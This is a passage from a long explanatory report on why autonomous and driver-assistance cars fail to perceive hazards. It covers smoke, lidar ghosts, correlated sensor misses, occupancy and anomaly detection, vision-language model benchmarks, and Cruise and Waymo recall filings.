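Wet roads make the problem worse than these results show. The researchers calculated that a car at 30 mph needs about 51 metres to stop on wet asphalt, twice as far as on dry, so its detector has to recognise the sign from twice the distance in a poorer image. They still used the dry-road distance as the pass mark in every scene, including those with rain. The results may also overstate the problem in other ways, because the detectors were general-purpose networks without extra training on driving images and had no lidar or radar. The experiment shows which conditions are hardest for cameras, but not how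 often a Tesla would fail in them.

### The Zoox taxi that drove into smoke

Zoox's driverless taxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, but one still drove into heavy smoke in Las Vegas on 20 June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. The taxi was empty. Zoox's account appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the form a company uses to notify the regulator of a defect.

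Smoke obscured an active fire scene, and firefighters had not yet placed cones. The taxi entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Nobody was hurt. A remote worker guided the taxi back out, and the firefighters then placed cones across two of the three lanes.

Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles with software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". NHTSA's first version of the filing, dated 8 July, describes an interim measure to keep the taxis away from active fires. Zoox released new software on 15 July. It told the agency it had experienced only one such event. But Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) notes that the top US car-safety official had complained a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews.

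The filing leaves the cause blank, so it doesn't show whether the sensors failed to detect the smoke or the software registered it and responded too late. The difference matters because smoke can be a warning as well as an obstruction. Radar might pass through it and correctly show a clear lane, but a driver would stop anyway, because heavy smoke across a road means there may be a fire and people working around it. An extra sensor can't supply that knowledge, so developers have to train the software to recognise smoke as something to avoid.

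### Pedestrians who exist only behind glass

Lidar can also show people where there are none. It calculates positions as if each pulse travelled in a straight line, which is wrong when glass reflects the pulse. Suppose a pulse bounces off a shop window 10 metres from the car and hits a pedestrian 4 metres further on. If the light returns by the same route, it has travelled 14 metres each way, so the lidar places the pedestrian 14 metres away in the direction of the window, inside the shop.

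Engineers call these false points ghosts. According to *Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara and colleagues, 2026), ghosts have become more common as manufacturers have made lidar more sensitive, because a sensor that can detect faint, distant objects also detects faint reflections.

An ordinary lidar keeps only the strongest peaks in the returning light. Researchers connected to the electronics inside a lidar and recorded how the light rose and fell over time, in steps of about a billionth of a second. They collected 24,412 labelled frames at ten places with a lot of glass, and trained a network to classify each peak as an object, glass, a ghost or noise. The network removed 92% of the ghost points.

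They then ran a standard lidar pedestrian detector on another 102 frames. When the lidar kept its three strongest peaks, the detector reported 67.9% of the ghosts as pedestrians. After the network removed the ghost points, that figure fell to 1.34%.

The improvement is large, but the test was small, and the researchers had chosen places where ghosts were likely. The 67.9% is a share of ghosts, not of all the pedestrians a car reports. The score also leaves out real pedestrians, so it doesn't measure whether the network also removed some of them. Most commercial lidars don't provide the full signal. Ikeda and colleagues collected their data in clear weather.

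A camera won't always reveal that a ghost is false, because the same window can show it a reflection of the same pedestrian in the same direction. Software that checks whether the two sensors agree may well then accept a pedestrian who isn't there.

### When two sensors miss the same object

The usual argument for a second sensor is that the car would miss a hazard only if both sensors failed at once. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of hazards, and the car brakes if either detects one. Out of a million hazards, each sensor misses 10,000.

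- If their errors are independent, both miss 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. That is 100 hazards.
- If the same fog causes every miss, both miss the same 1%. That is 10,000 hazards.
- If the same fog causes half of each sensor's misses and the rest are independent, both miss about 0.5%. That is roughly 5,000 hazards.

In the third case, half of each sensor's misses have nothing to do with the other's, yet the car still misses 50 times as many hazards as it would if all the errors were independent. A company that estimates safety by multiplying the two sensors' miss rates can therefore greatly underestimate how many hazards its cars miss.

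Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one camera detector and one lidar detector separately on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and checked which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%.

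The camera therefore missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar 39.8%. If those misses were independent, both would have missed 21.3%. Distance explains some of the difference, because faraway objects are hard for both sensors. But the same calculation gives too low a figure at every distance:

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
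| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

Some of the remaining overlap probably comes from small or partly hidden objects, which are difficult for both sensors. The study didn't separate the results by weather, so the table can't show whether fog increases the overlap.

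These miss rates are much higher than those of a working car. The detectors did not combine their results, and a detection counted only if it overlapped the real object by more than 30% when seen from above. A pedestrian whom the camera recognised but placed at the wrong distance could therefore count as missed.

The share of objects that only the camera found also differed by type. It was 16.8% for traffic cones but 2.9% for trucks, because a small cone reflects few laser pulses. These objects were most common at 10 to 30 metres, where engineers usually trust lidar more.

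When the sensors disagree, the car needs a rule for which reading to use. The Tesla in the Delray Beach crash could begin emergency braking only if its camera and radar readings matched. Modern fusion networks learn from training data how much weight to give each sensor, but engineers can't easily inspect what they have learned. Cao and colleagues gave four such networks a map of where each sensor tends to be reliable. Average precision rose by 0.1 to 1.3 points, with the smallest gain in the network that already adapted best.

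### Cameras alone or several sensors?

One argument for using only cameras is that people drive by sight, and road signs, lights and markings are made to be seen. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car. A car with only cameras avoids ghost objects from lidar and doesn't have to resolve conflicting readings from different kinds of sensors. Better software can also make up for some missing hardware, as it apparently did when a newer version of FSD detected a painted wall.

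Musk has reportedly given a narrower reason. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item, summarises reporting by the American site Electrek. According to that summary, Tesla's engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and Musk overruled them. He reportedly later acknowledged in private that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said that no satisfactory radar existed. If this second-hand account is accurate, the dispute was partly about the radar available in 2021, and better radar has since come onto the market.

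The case for several sensors is that software can't recover what a sensor never recorded. A lidar can detect a car in front of a low sun, and a radar can detect one behind a cloud of dust. In the nuScenes test, the lidar found more than a fifth of all objects on its own. The camera also found some that the lidar missed, so the result supports using both rather than replacing cameras with lidar.

None of this proves that camera-only cars crash more often. There is no comparable count of crashes in the same weather for cars with more sensors to set against the nine Tesla crashes. Comparing Teslas using FSD with driverless taxis is harder still because the Teslas have a human driver. People also crash in fog and low sun. A camera-only car could be safe in such conditions if it reliably recognised that its view was poor and slowed down in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's system did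 not recognise soon enough that its view was poor, which is the best evidence against it.

A car's ability to detect glare or fog matters even more without a driver. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Nobody inside can respond to a yellow alert by taking the wheel, so the car has to slow down by itself. NHTSA opened an inquiry that day, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), but it concerns how Tesla certified the vehicle, not its sensors.

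## 2020 to 2026: detecting objects that have no label

Lidar can measure the distance to an overturned lorry as easily as to an upright one, but the network that processes its points may have no label that fits. A classifier still has to pick a label from its list, and an object detector may report nothing. Adding sensors doesn't add labels to the list, so engineers have tried predicting which parts of space are occupied, scoring how unfamiliar each part of an image looks, using ordinary language instead of fixed labels, and writing rules that override implausible labels.

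### Filled or empty

An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cells, called voxels, and predicts the probability that something fills each one. It can therefore detect an overturned lorry without identifying it as a lorry. Tesla adopted the method to address two problems (42how, 2022). A camera-only system normally has to recognise an object before it can report it, so it may miss a lorry on its side if the training data contained nothing like it. Tesla's earlier flat map of the drivable road surface also couldn't properly represent an obstacle that hangs above the road.

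Cells also describe irregular shapes better than boxes do. *Scene as Occupancy* (2023) gives the example of a truck with gas pipes sticking out behind it. A box around the truck's body leaves out the pipes, and a box around everything includes a lot of empty space.

*VoxSAOR* (2026) uses a typical research grid. It extends 51.2 metres ahead, 25.6 metres to each side and 6.4 metres in height, with cells 0.2 metres wide:

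- 256 × 256 × 32 = 2,097,152 cells

Most of these cells contain only air, so a network could get nearly all of them right by predicting "empty" everywhere. Researchers therefore score the filled cells by intersection over union, the same measure they use for boxes. If 10,000 cells are really filled and the network marks 9,000 as filled, 7,500 of them correctly, the score is 7,500 / 11,500, or 65%.

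Occupancy networks still miss objects and mark empty space as occupied. If a network wrongly marked one cell in 10,000 as occupied, each frame would contain about 200 such errors. The software could ignore isolated occupied cells, but then it might also ignore thin objects such as the poles and chains that Waymo's cars have hit. A network that uses only cameras has to infer depth from appearance, so it could mark a wall painted to look like the road as empty space.

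The research grid is also too short for motorways. A car at 110 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 67 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. Commercial systems may well use larger grids.

Many research networks still predict a label for each filled cell. In one dataset used by *VoxDet* (2025), every cell has one of 20 labels, 19 for kinds of thing and one for "empty". *VoxDet* also reports wrong labels in the reference data, so a correct prediction can be counted as wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) addresses objects that such labels don't cover.

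### What a filled cell leaves out

Suppose a plastic bag and a rock are lying in the lane, each 40 centimetres across and filling a block of 2 × 2 × 2 cells. A driver would run over the bag but steer around the rock. A car that detects only which cells are full has to treat them alike. It will hit the rock if it ignores both, and if it brakes hard for both, the vehicle behind may run into it, as happened when a Li Auto car braked for a picture of a truck.

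Labels also help to predict movement. Tesla's network partly makes up for missing labels by predicting how the filled cells will move. This could have helped in Tempe, where Uber's software lost Elaine Herzberg's movement history whenever her label changed. But a child waiting at the kerb and a post of the same height are both stationary, and only the label indicates that the child might step into the road. Occupancy is therefore more useful as a backup to labels than as a replacement.

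### Scoring how unfamiliar something looks

Anomaly detection keeps the list of labels and gives each part of the image a high score if it fits none of them well. Engineers call the method open-set recognition if the software then labels high-scoring parts "unknown".

One anomaly detector is PixOOD, which de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, adapted to run on the kind of computer that fits in a vehicle. It divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and processes each one as follows:

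1. A network trained on general images turns the patch into a list of numbers.
2. For each of 19 street categories, such as road or car, the software computes a classifier score and the distance to the nearest of 1,000 typical examples.
3. It combines these two values into a ratio, r, which is high if the patch looks more like that category than like an unknown object.
4. A function F converts the ratio into the share of ordinary patches in that category that fit no better than this one.

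The anomaly score is one minus the best of the 19 results, where c stands for a category:

s = 1 − max F_c(r_c)

Suppose a patch shows part of a mattress on the road, and its best result is 0.03, for "road". Only 3% of ordinary road patches fit that badly, so the patch gets an anomaly score of 0.97. A patch of plain tarmac with a result of 0.60 for "road" scores 0.40. All 19 results can be close to zero, which the softmax formula can't express because its shares have to add up to 100%.

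Researchers usually set a detector's threshold so that it flags 95% of the pixels on unusual objects, then report the share of ordinary pixels it also flags by mistake. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, compared their method with earlier ones on two collections of road scenes. SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC) dates from 2021, and ISSU is larger and newer. "Obstacles" are on the road surface, while "anomalies" can be anywhere in the scene. The ISSU figures are for its temporal subset.

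| Method | SMIYC obstacles | SMIYC anomalies | ISSU obstacles | ISSU anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.2% | 2.0% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| RbA | 0.1% | 4.6% | 87.9% | 91.6% |
| PixOOD | 0.3% | 54.3% | 10.8% | 80.7% |
| SAFe | 0.04% | 4.1% | 4.8% | 20.4% |

UNO is nearly perfect on SMIYC, but on ISSU it flags more than 90% of ordinary pixels when set to catch 95% of the unusual ones. The methods in the ISSU columns learned what is normal from Cityscapes, a different set of street scenes. Training on ISSU's own images reduced UNO's false alarms from 92.9% to 3.0% for anomalies in the static subset, but only from 92.4% to 89.7% in the temporal subset. An ordinary street can look unfamiliar if the training images come from other streets, so a car that drives into a new city might raise alarms everywhere.

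SAFe holds up much better. It uses general image networks trained on far more varied pictures, and a separate program that outlines objects so that each can get a single score. It also uses that program to find "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and gives those areas the lowest possible score. This removes many false alarms, but it also suppresses any obstacle that the program mistakes for part of the road. That may be why the step raised false alarms from 6.7% to 11.0% in one test with small lost objects, since the detector needs a much lower threshold to recover the wrongly suppressed pixels.

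A score based on pixel counts can also be high when a detector misses an object entirely. If a test contains one object of 20,000 pixels and another of 1,000, a detector that finds only the larger one still flags 95% of the object pixels.

De Martino and colleagues found a bigger problem with the usual tests, which exclude everything outside the road area. On LostAndFound, a collection of pictures with small objects on the road, PixOOD's false-alarm rate rose from 1.81% to 70.49% when the researchers counted the whole picture, because the detector also flagged much of the scenery. To ignore alarms away from the road, a car would have to know exactly where the road is, and it could still miss an animal about to run into the road.

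Speed is another obstacle. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation, during which a car at 54 km/h travels 115 metres. The adapted PixOOD processes up to 75 images a second on a vehicle computer, but only after shrinking them to 640 pixels wide. The 1.81% false-alarm rate came from images 2,048 pixels wide. The same design had a false-alarm rate of 37% at 640 pixels, in a test on railway scenes with artificial obstacles.

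### Searching for objects by description

An open-vocabulary detector searches an image for whatever a written prompt describes, so adding a new category takes only a new word in the prompt. One network turns the text into a list of numbers, another does the same for each region of the image, and the detector reports the regions whose numbers are close to those of the text.

However, someone still has to choose the search words, and few engineers would anticipate an object such as a mattress that has fallen off a van. A general prompt such as "object on the street" avoids this problem but may work poorly. Grounding DINO, for example, repeatedly missed a robot when given such a prompt.

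Networks that link images and text can also support anomaly detection. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 2.89% on SMIYC's anomalies, about the same as an earlier method, Maskomaly. Its method did much better than Maskomaly with small objects on the road, which the paper attributes to a filter based on where things are in the image. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports only a small drop in the false-alarm rate on another test, from 13.2% to 12.9%. In these two cases, language brought little improvement on large, varied objects.

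### Answers that do not depend on the image

A vision-language model can describe a scene in free-form text, so it doesn't need a list of labels. But it can also produce a plausible answer without using the picture.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these models with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about 19,200 images. For some questions, the models had to say whether a particular road user was going ahead or turning, with three possible answers. The researchers then repeated the same questions with a completely black image. The table gives the share of correct answers. Guessing would get about 33% right.

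| Who answered | With the image | With a black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, smaller version | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, larger version | 60.0% | 23.5% |

GPT-4o scored the same with and without the picture. Xie and colleagues found that models could guess answers from the camera name and object position given in the questions. GPT-4o may still have used the picture when it had one, because it could have got different questions right each time. The larger Qwen2-VL clearly used the image. Even so, a score of 59% on this test is poor evidence that a model can perceive traffic.

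The researchers also damaged the images in 15 ways, for example with fog, darkness or missing frames. People's accuracy fell considerably, while most models' scores barely changed. When a question mentioned the damage, several models more often replied that they could not tell, and LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy dropped by about 20 percentage points. The models could often identify the damage when asked, but rarely mentioned it otherwise.

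Newer models have the same weakness. In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) asked each question twice. The first time, they gave the model all the camera views and frames it needed. The second time, they left out something essential, such as the earlier frames that show whether a car is moving, so the correct response was to decline to answer. The main test had 2,830 questions.

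| Model | Correct with the evidence | Answered without it | Correct both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67% | 30% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55% | 51% | 17% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55% | 56% | 14% |
| Molmo2-ER | 54% | 59% | 14% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39% | 71% | 9% |

Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of the questions about movement correctly when it had the evidence. But it almost never declined to answer, even when it lacked the evidence, so it responded correctly in both cases for only 1% of the questions.

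Training can largely correct this. After the researchers trained two of the models on such pairs, Gemma answered 0.4% of the time when the evidence was missing, and Qwen 1.7%. Both also gave more correct answers when they had the evidence. However, the training and test questions came from the same collection of recordings and the same procedure, so the models may have learned which kinds of input to decline in this test.

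A car could compensate for a model's errors if the model became less confident when it was likely to be wrong. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, using five models and four kinds of artificial damage: glare, fog, motion blur and a partly blocked lens. On questions about objects around the car, glare reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42% to 30% and increased the average gap between its confidence and accuracy from 50 to 63 percentage points. If nearly all of that gap was overconfidence, the model was more than 90% confident both with and without glare.

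NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which is designed for driving, did better, falling from 50% to 45%. But on clear images, its uncertainty score separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Mammen and colleagues tested only models small enough to be practical in a car, so larger ones might do better.

### Omitted cues and invented objects

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive-P2D*, used 6,650 questions to examine how well models get from perceiving a scene to choosing an action. Each question is about a single image from a front camera, and experienced drivers supplied the correct answers. These are the scores of three of the best models:

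| Question | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object matters most? | 67% | 63% | 68% |
| What is this object doing? | 74% | 74% | 68% |
| What are the weather and light like? | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| Is there anything special, such as roadworks or an accident? | 46% | 26% | 38% |
| What is the best action? | 57% | 49% | 55% |
| Is this action safe? | 52% | 55% | 38% |

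The models did worst at identifying roadworks, accidents and similar conditions, although interpreting unusual scenes is the main reason to put such a model in a car. The question format may explain some of the low scores, because a question can have several correct answers.

Tang and colleagues also sorted the errors in two Qwen models' explanations. Faulty logic was the most common, followed by omitted cues, such as a turn signal, and invented objects or details. Some correct answers came with a faulty explanation, so an engineer can't rely on the explanation to find out why a model chose an action.

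The researchers also tested the models on 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes. A model that is right about 60% of single scenes, for example, should get both scenes right in 36% of pairs if its errors are independent. Almost every model did worse than its own single-scene accuracy would predict in this way, which suggests that the models often relied on features the two scenes shared and missed the detail that mattered.

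These tests used recorded images. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, September 2026) tested whether four general-purpose models could drive a real Toyota Corolla through a 127-metre course of cones in a car park. Each model received camera images and chose the steering and speed, with a person ready to brake. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and the other three never finished it.

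In eight of the 11 attempts, the model misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. The cones were plainly visible, so the error was not a missed detection or a wrong label. GPT-5.6 Sol assumed that cone colour marked the two sides of the lane, which was not true on this course. Claude Fable 5.1's review of its second attempt reads, "I picked the wrong side of the boundary again." On its third attempt, it got past that corner and made it 45% of the way through the course.

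The experiment included only one session per model, and the models probably had no special training in driving. The car's limited steering also made mistakes harder to correct. Still, a model that can name every object in a scene may not work out where the car should go.

### Rules that overrule a label

Drivers often infer what they can't see from what other drivers do. If several cars ahead swerve at the same place, there is probably something on the road. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote rules of this kind and tested them in CARLA, a driving simulator.

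Neural networks first detected the vehicles and what each was doing, such as turning or changing lanes. The rules then checked whether this behaviour fitted the rest of the scene, and overrode the networks whenever the two disagreed. If the network detected no red light but traffic was crossing in front of the car, the rules changed the output to red. If at least two vehicles changed lanes at about the same place within 20 seconds and there was no junction nearby, the system reported an obstacle.

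The table gives recall, the share of red lights or obstacles that the system found.

| Simulated test | Network alone | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights, Town 1, in rain | 14% | 99% |
| Red lights, Town 4 | 8% | 21% |
| Stopped vehicle, Town 3 | 49% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar animals, Town 3 | 0% | 29% |
| Unfamiliar animals, Town 4 | 0% | 33% |

The red-light results are for recordings with 100 other vehicles. The rules helped in every recording, but the network they corrected was very weak. It missed 86% of red lights, so it left far more errors to correct than a commercial system would.

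The perfect score for stopped vehicles follows from the design of the test. Every frame contained an obstruction, and every recording showed a group of cars changing lanes, so a program that always reported an obstacle would also have scored 100%.

The animals were a harder test because the network had never been trained on them and most frames contained none. For this test, the system applied the rules only when a measure of the network's uncertainty was high, much as an anomaly detector would. It raised no false alarms but missed about two thirds of the animals. In Town 3, the network alone had an accuracy of 93% without finding any animals, because they were so rare.

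Kimbrell and colleagues write that the method will always bring an improvement, but a rule can replace a correct label with a wrong one. Under one of their rules, a stopped vehicle in front means the light is red, which would be wrong if that vehicle had broken down at a green light. Cars may also change lanes together to follow an exit sign. Simulated drivers behave more predictably than real ones, and on an empty road there are no other drivers whose behavior the rules can use.

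The same approach might help with the billboard that made a Tesla stop. Kimbrell and colleagues suggest that if the cars ahead drive past an apparent stop sign without stopping, it probably isn't a real one, but they did not test that case.

### Which of these methods run in cars

Kimbrell and colleagues tested their rules only in simulation. The published results for the anomaly detectors come from recorded images. The fast version of PixOOD ran on a vehicle computer, but the computer wasn't controlling a vehicle. A carmaker could be using similar methods without announcing it.

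Ashok Elluswamy, now Tesla's vice-president of AI, presented the company's version of occupancy prediction in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote* (2022). Two months later, Teslarati quoted him as saying that its predictions already prevented many collisions in customers' cars. For example, he said that Autopilot stopped about 40 drivers a day who would have crashed by pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. This is Tesla's own figure, and prevented crashes are hard to count. Elluswamy has since described Full Self-Driving as a single end-to-end network, so his 2022 statement may not apply to the current software.

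Waymo's cars also use a vision-language model. None of the tests described here included it, and most gave the tested models only camera images. Waymo's software also receives lidar and radar data, so it can still detect an obstacle that the vision-language model omits.

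## 2023 to 2026: what driverless fleets failed to recognise, and how often

Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, but they have hit chains, gates, a utility pole and a pickup truck being towed. Most of the public evidence comes from recalls, which a company must file with NHTSA when it decides its vehicles have a safety defect. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update that the company installs itself. The recall covers every car that ran the faulty software, so the number of vehicles recalled reflects the size of the fleet, not how many cars made the error.

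| When | Vehicles recalled | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Cruise, 300 | Hit the back of an articulated bus | New software two days later |
| October 2023 | Cruise, 950 | Dragged a pedestrian after hitting her | New software; driverless service already paused |
| December 2023 | Waymo, 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | New software |
| December 2022 to December 2024 | Waymo, 1,212 | 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers | New software |
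| May 2024 | Waymo, 672 | Hit a utility pole | New software and a corrected map |
| September to November 2025 | Waymo, 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | New software |
| April 2026 | Waymo, 3,791 | Drove on towards flood water | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| April and May 2026 | Waymo, 3,871 | 13 entries into closed or partly closed freeways | New software, after a halt to some freeway driving |

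These are the companies' own accounts. All eight filings leave the cause field blank or mark it "not reported", so the only explanation is the company's description of the defect.

### A hidden bus and a hidden pedestrian

On 23 March 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated, two-section bus in San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the taxi's software detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of it, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, but the bus was slowing down, so the taxi braked too late.

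A few seconds of this error can cause a crash. Suppose the bus is moving at 5 metres a second and brakes at 1.5 m/s². Software that treats its speed as constant predicts that the bus will travel 15 metres in the next three seconds, but the bus travels only 8.25. The taxi then has almost 7 metres less room than the software predicted.

The rear of the bus was visible, so the sensors could measure its slowing directly. But the software gave more weight to an assumption about how that type of object moves than to the measurements, as Uber's software did in Tempe when it expected a bicycle to follow its lane. Cruise had introduced the fault in a January release and knew of no other collision that resulted from it.

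In a much worse crash on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) says that the taxi "braked aggressively" but still hit her. Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash, found that the taxi had slowed only marginally before hitting her, according to Carrier Management (2024). Both can be true if the taxi began braking a fraction of a second before the impact. Exponent also concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the first collision.

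The taxi ran over her with its left wheel and stopped. Cruise's software then had to stay put or pull over, depending on where the impact was, who was involved and how severe it seemed. It registered the frontal impact as a side impact and chose to pull over. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 mph. Cruise reported the same distance and error in its own statement.

Most of the pedestrian's body was too low for the lidar to detect. But Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that her feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera on the left side from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. It also got the taxi's position wrong. The taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, so there was little reason to pull over.

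A driver who had just seen a woman fall in front of the car would assume she was still there, even if she was out of sight. Cruise's software had detected the other car hitting her, but the taxi still moved off. The remedy changed how the software responds to a collision, and Cruise said the new version would have kept the taxi stationary. The filing mentions no change to how the software tracks a person on the ground.

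### A towed pickup, a pole and some chains

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix drove along a central turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars hit it at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

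According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup was not following directly behind the tow truck. If the software predicted that the pickup would swing back into line, or go where its wheels pointed, the predicted path would have been clear of the cars. Waymo doesn't say which assumption failed. Nothing in the filing suggests that the cars failed to detect the pickup.

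Two human drivers would be unlikely to make such an unusual mistake within minutes of each other. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same errors, so one car after another can hit an odd vehicle for as long as it stays on the road. Shared software also makes repairs quick. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the crashes and finished updating all 444 cars 23 days later.

The utility pole was a different kind of error, because the perception system itself misjudged the object. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a crash:

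- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The filing doesn't define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. A car needs such an estimate because occupancy prediction alone doesn't distinguish a rock from a plastic bag. In Phoenix, the car detected a solid pole but scored it almost as if it were a bag.

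Combinations like this are hard to find in testing. If each condition held for one pole in 20, independently of the others, all four would hold for one in 160,000. A test driver might never come across such a pole, but a fleet that passed a million poles would encounter about six. Waymo improved the software's response to poles and added the missing road edges to its map, so the same crash would now require both repairs to fail.

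Collisions with chains and gates outnumber all the others in the table combined. NHTSA began investigating in May 2024 and cited seven collisions since December 2022. Waymo later told the agency about nine more. None caused an injury. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded, but does not give the number for each cause.

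A chain is difficult to detect. The lidar on the test car that Xie and colleagues drove through German roadworks has 128 beams covering 40 degrees vertically. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are 11 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so a level chain 2 centimetres thick could hang between them. A sagging chain would cross some beams but might return only a few points, which software could discard as noise. Waymo's lidars may have more closely spaced beams.

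Waymo says that a software release on 7 November 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The last of the 16 happened on 11 December, while Waymo was still installing the release across the fleet, and Waymo doesn't say in its filing whether that car already had it. Waymo filed the recall only in May 2025, more than four months after updating every car, so the date of a recall is a poor guide to when a fault was on the road.

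### Roadworks

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to help its cars recognise closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and entered lanes with active construction.

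In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, so the report does not show how many of the May entries were failures of recognition. Waymo is more definite about April and says that the cars did not recognise the ramp signs.

A row of cones closes a lane by how the cones are arranged, so software can detect every cone without working out which side is closed. General-purpose AI models had the same trouble when researchers let them drive a Toyota around a course of cones in a car park.

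By 29 June, Waymo had installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. The company also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that has entered a zone by mistake.

Xie and colleagues measured how much worse detectors perform when their training data contains few roadworks. They trained three detectors on different sets of recordings and tested each on the same German motorway site. The table gives average precision by day.

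| Detector | Trained on ordinary driving | Trained on these roadworks | Trained on both, plus simulated roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 45% | 76% | 79% |
| Camera only | 11% | 37% | 41% |
| Camera and lidar | 8% | 75% | 83% |

The detector that used both camera and lidar did worse than the lidar detector when it had been trained only on ordinary driving, perhaps because it had learned to rely on camera images, which looked different at the site. Once its training included real and simulated roadworks, the same design became the best of the three.

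The middle column probably overstates how well the detectors perform. Xie and colleagues trained and tested them on separate stretches of the same recordings, all from a construction corridor 6 to 7 kilometres long, so the test scenes were familiar. The figures in the first column may be low partly because some categories, such as barriers, are less common on ordinary roads.

Small objects were the hardest to find. A second experiment tested two detectors on photographs of American roadworks. Even after training on such photographs, the better one scored 51% on large objects, 38% on medium ones and 19% on small ones. "Small" usually means an area under 32 by 32 pixels, and distant cones fall well below that. In one of the team's narrower cameras, a 75-centimetre cone 100 metres away is about 12 pixels high, and a car at 65 mph covers that distance in 3.4 seconds.

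The best of three models that search for objects from a written description scored only 4% on the same photographs, compared with 38% overall for the detector trained on them.

Xie and colleagues also tested two networks that plan a path directly from sensor data. By day, the path they planned for two seconds ahead ran into a vehicle, barrier or other labelled object in 5 to 6% of frames. The tests replayed recordings, so the networks could not correct their course as they would on the road. Xie and colleagues did not test Waymo's software, but their results show that what networks learn on ordinary roads transfers poorly to roadworks.

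### Flood water and school buses

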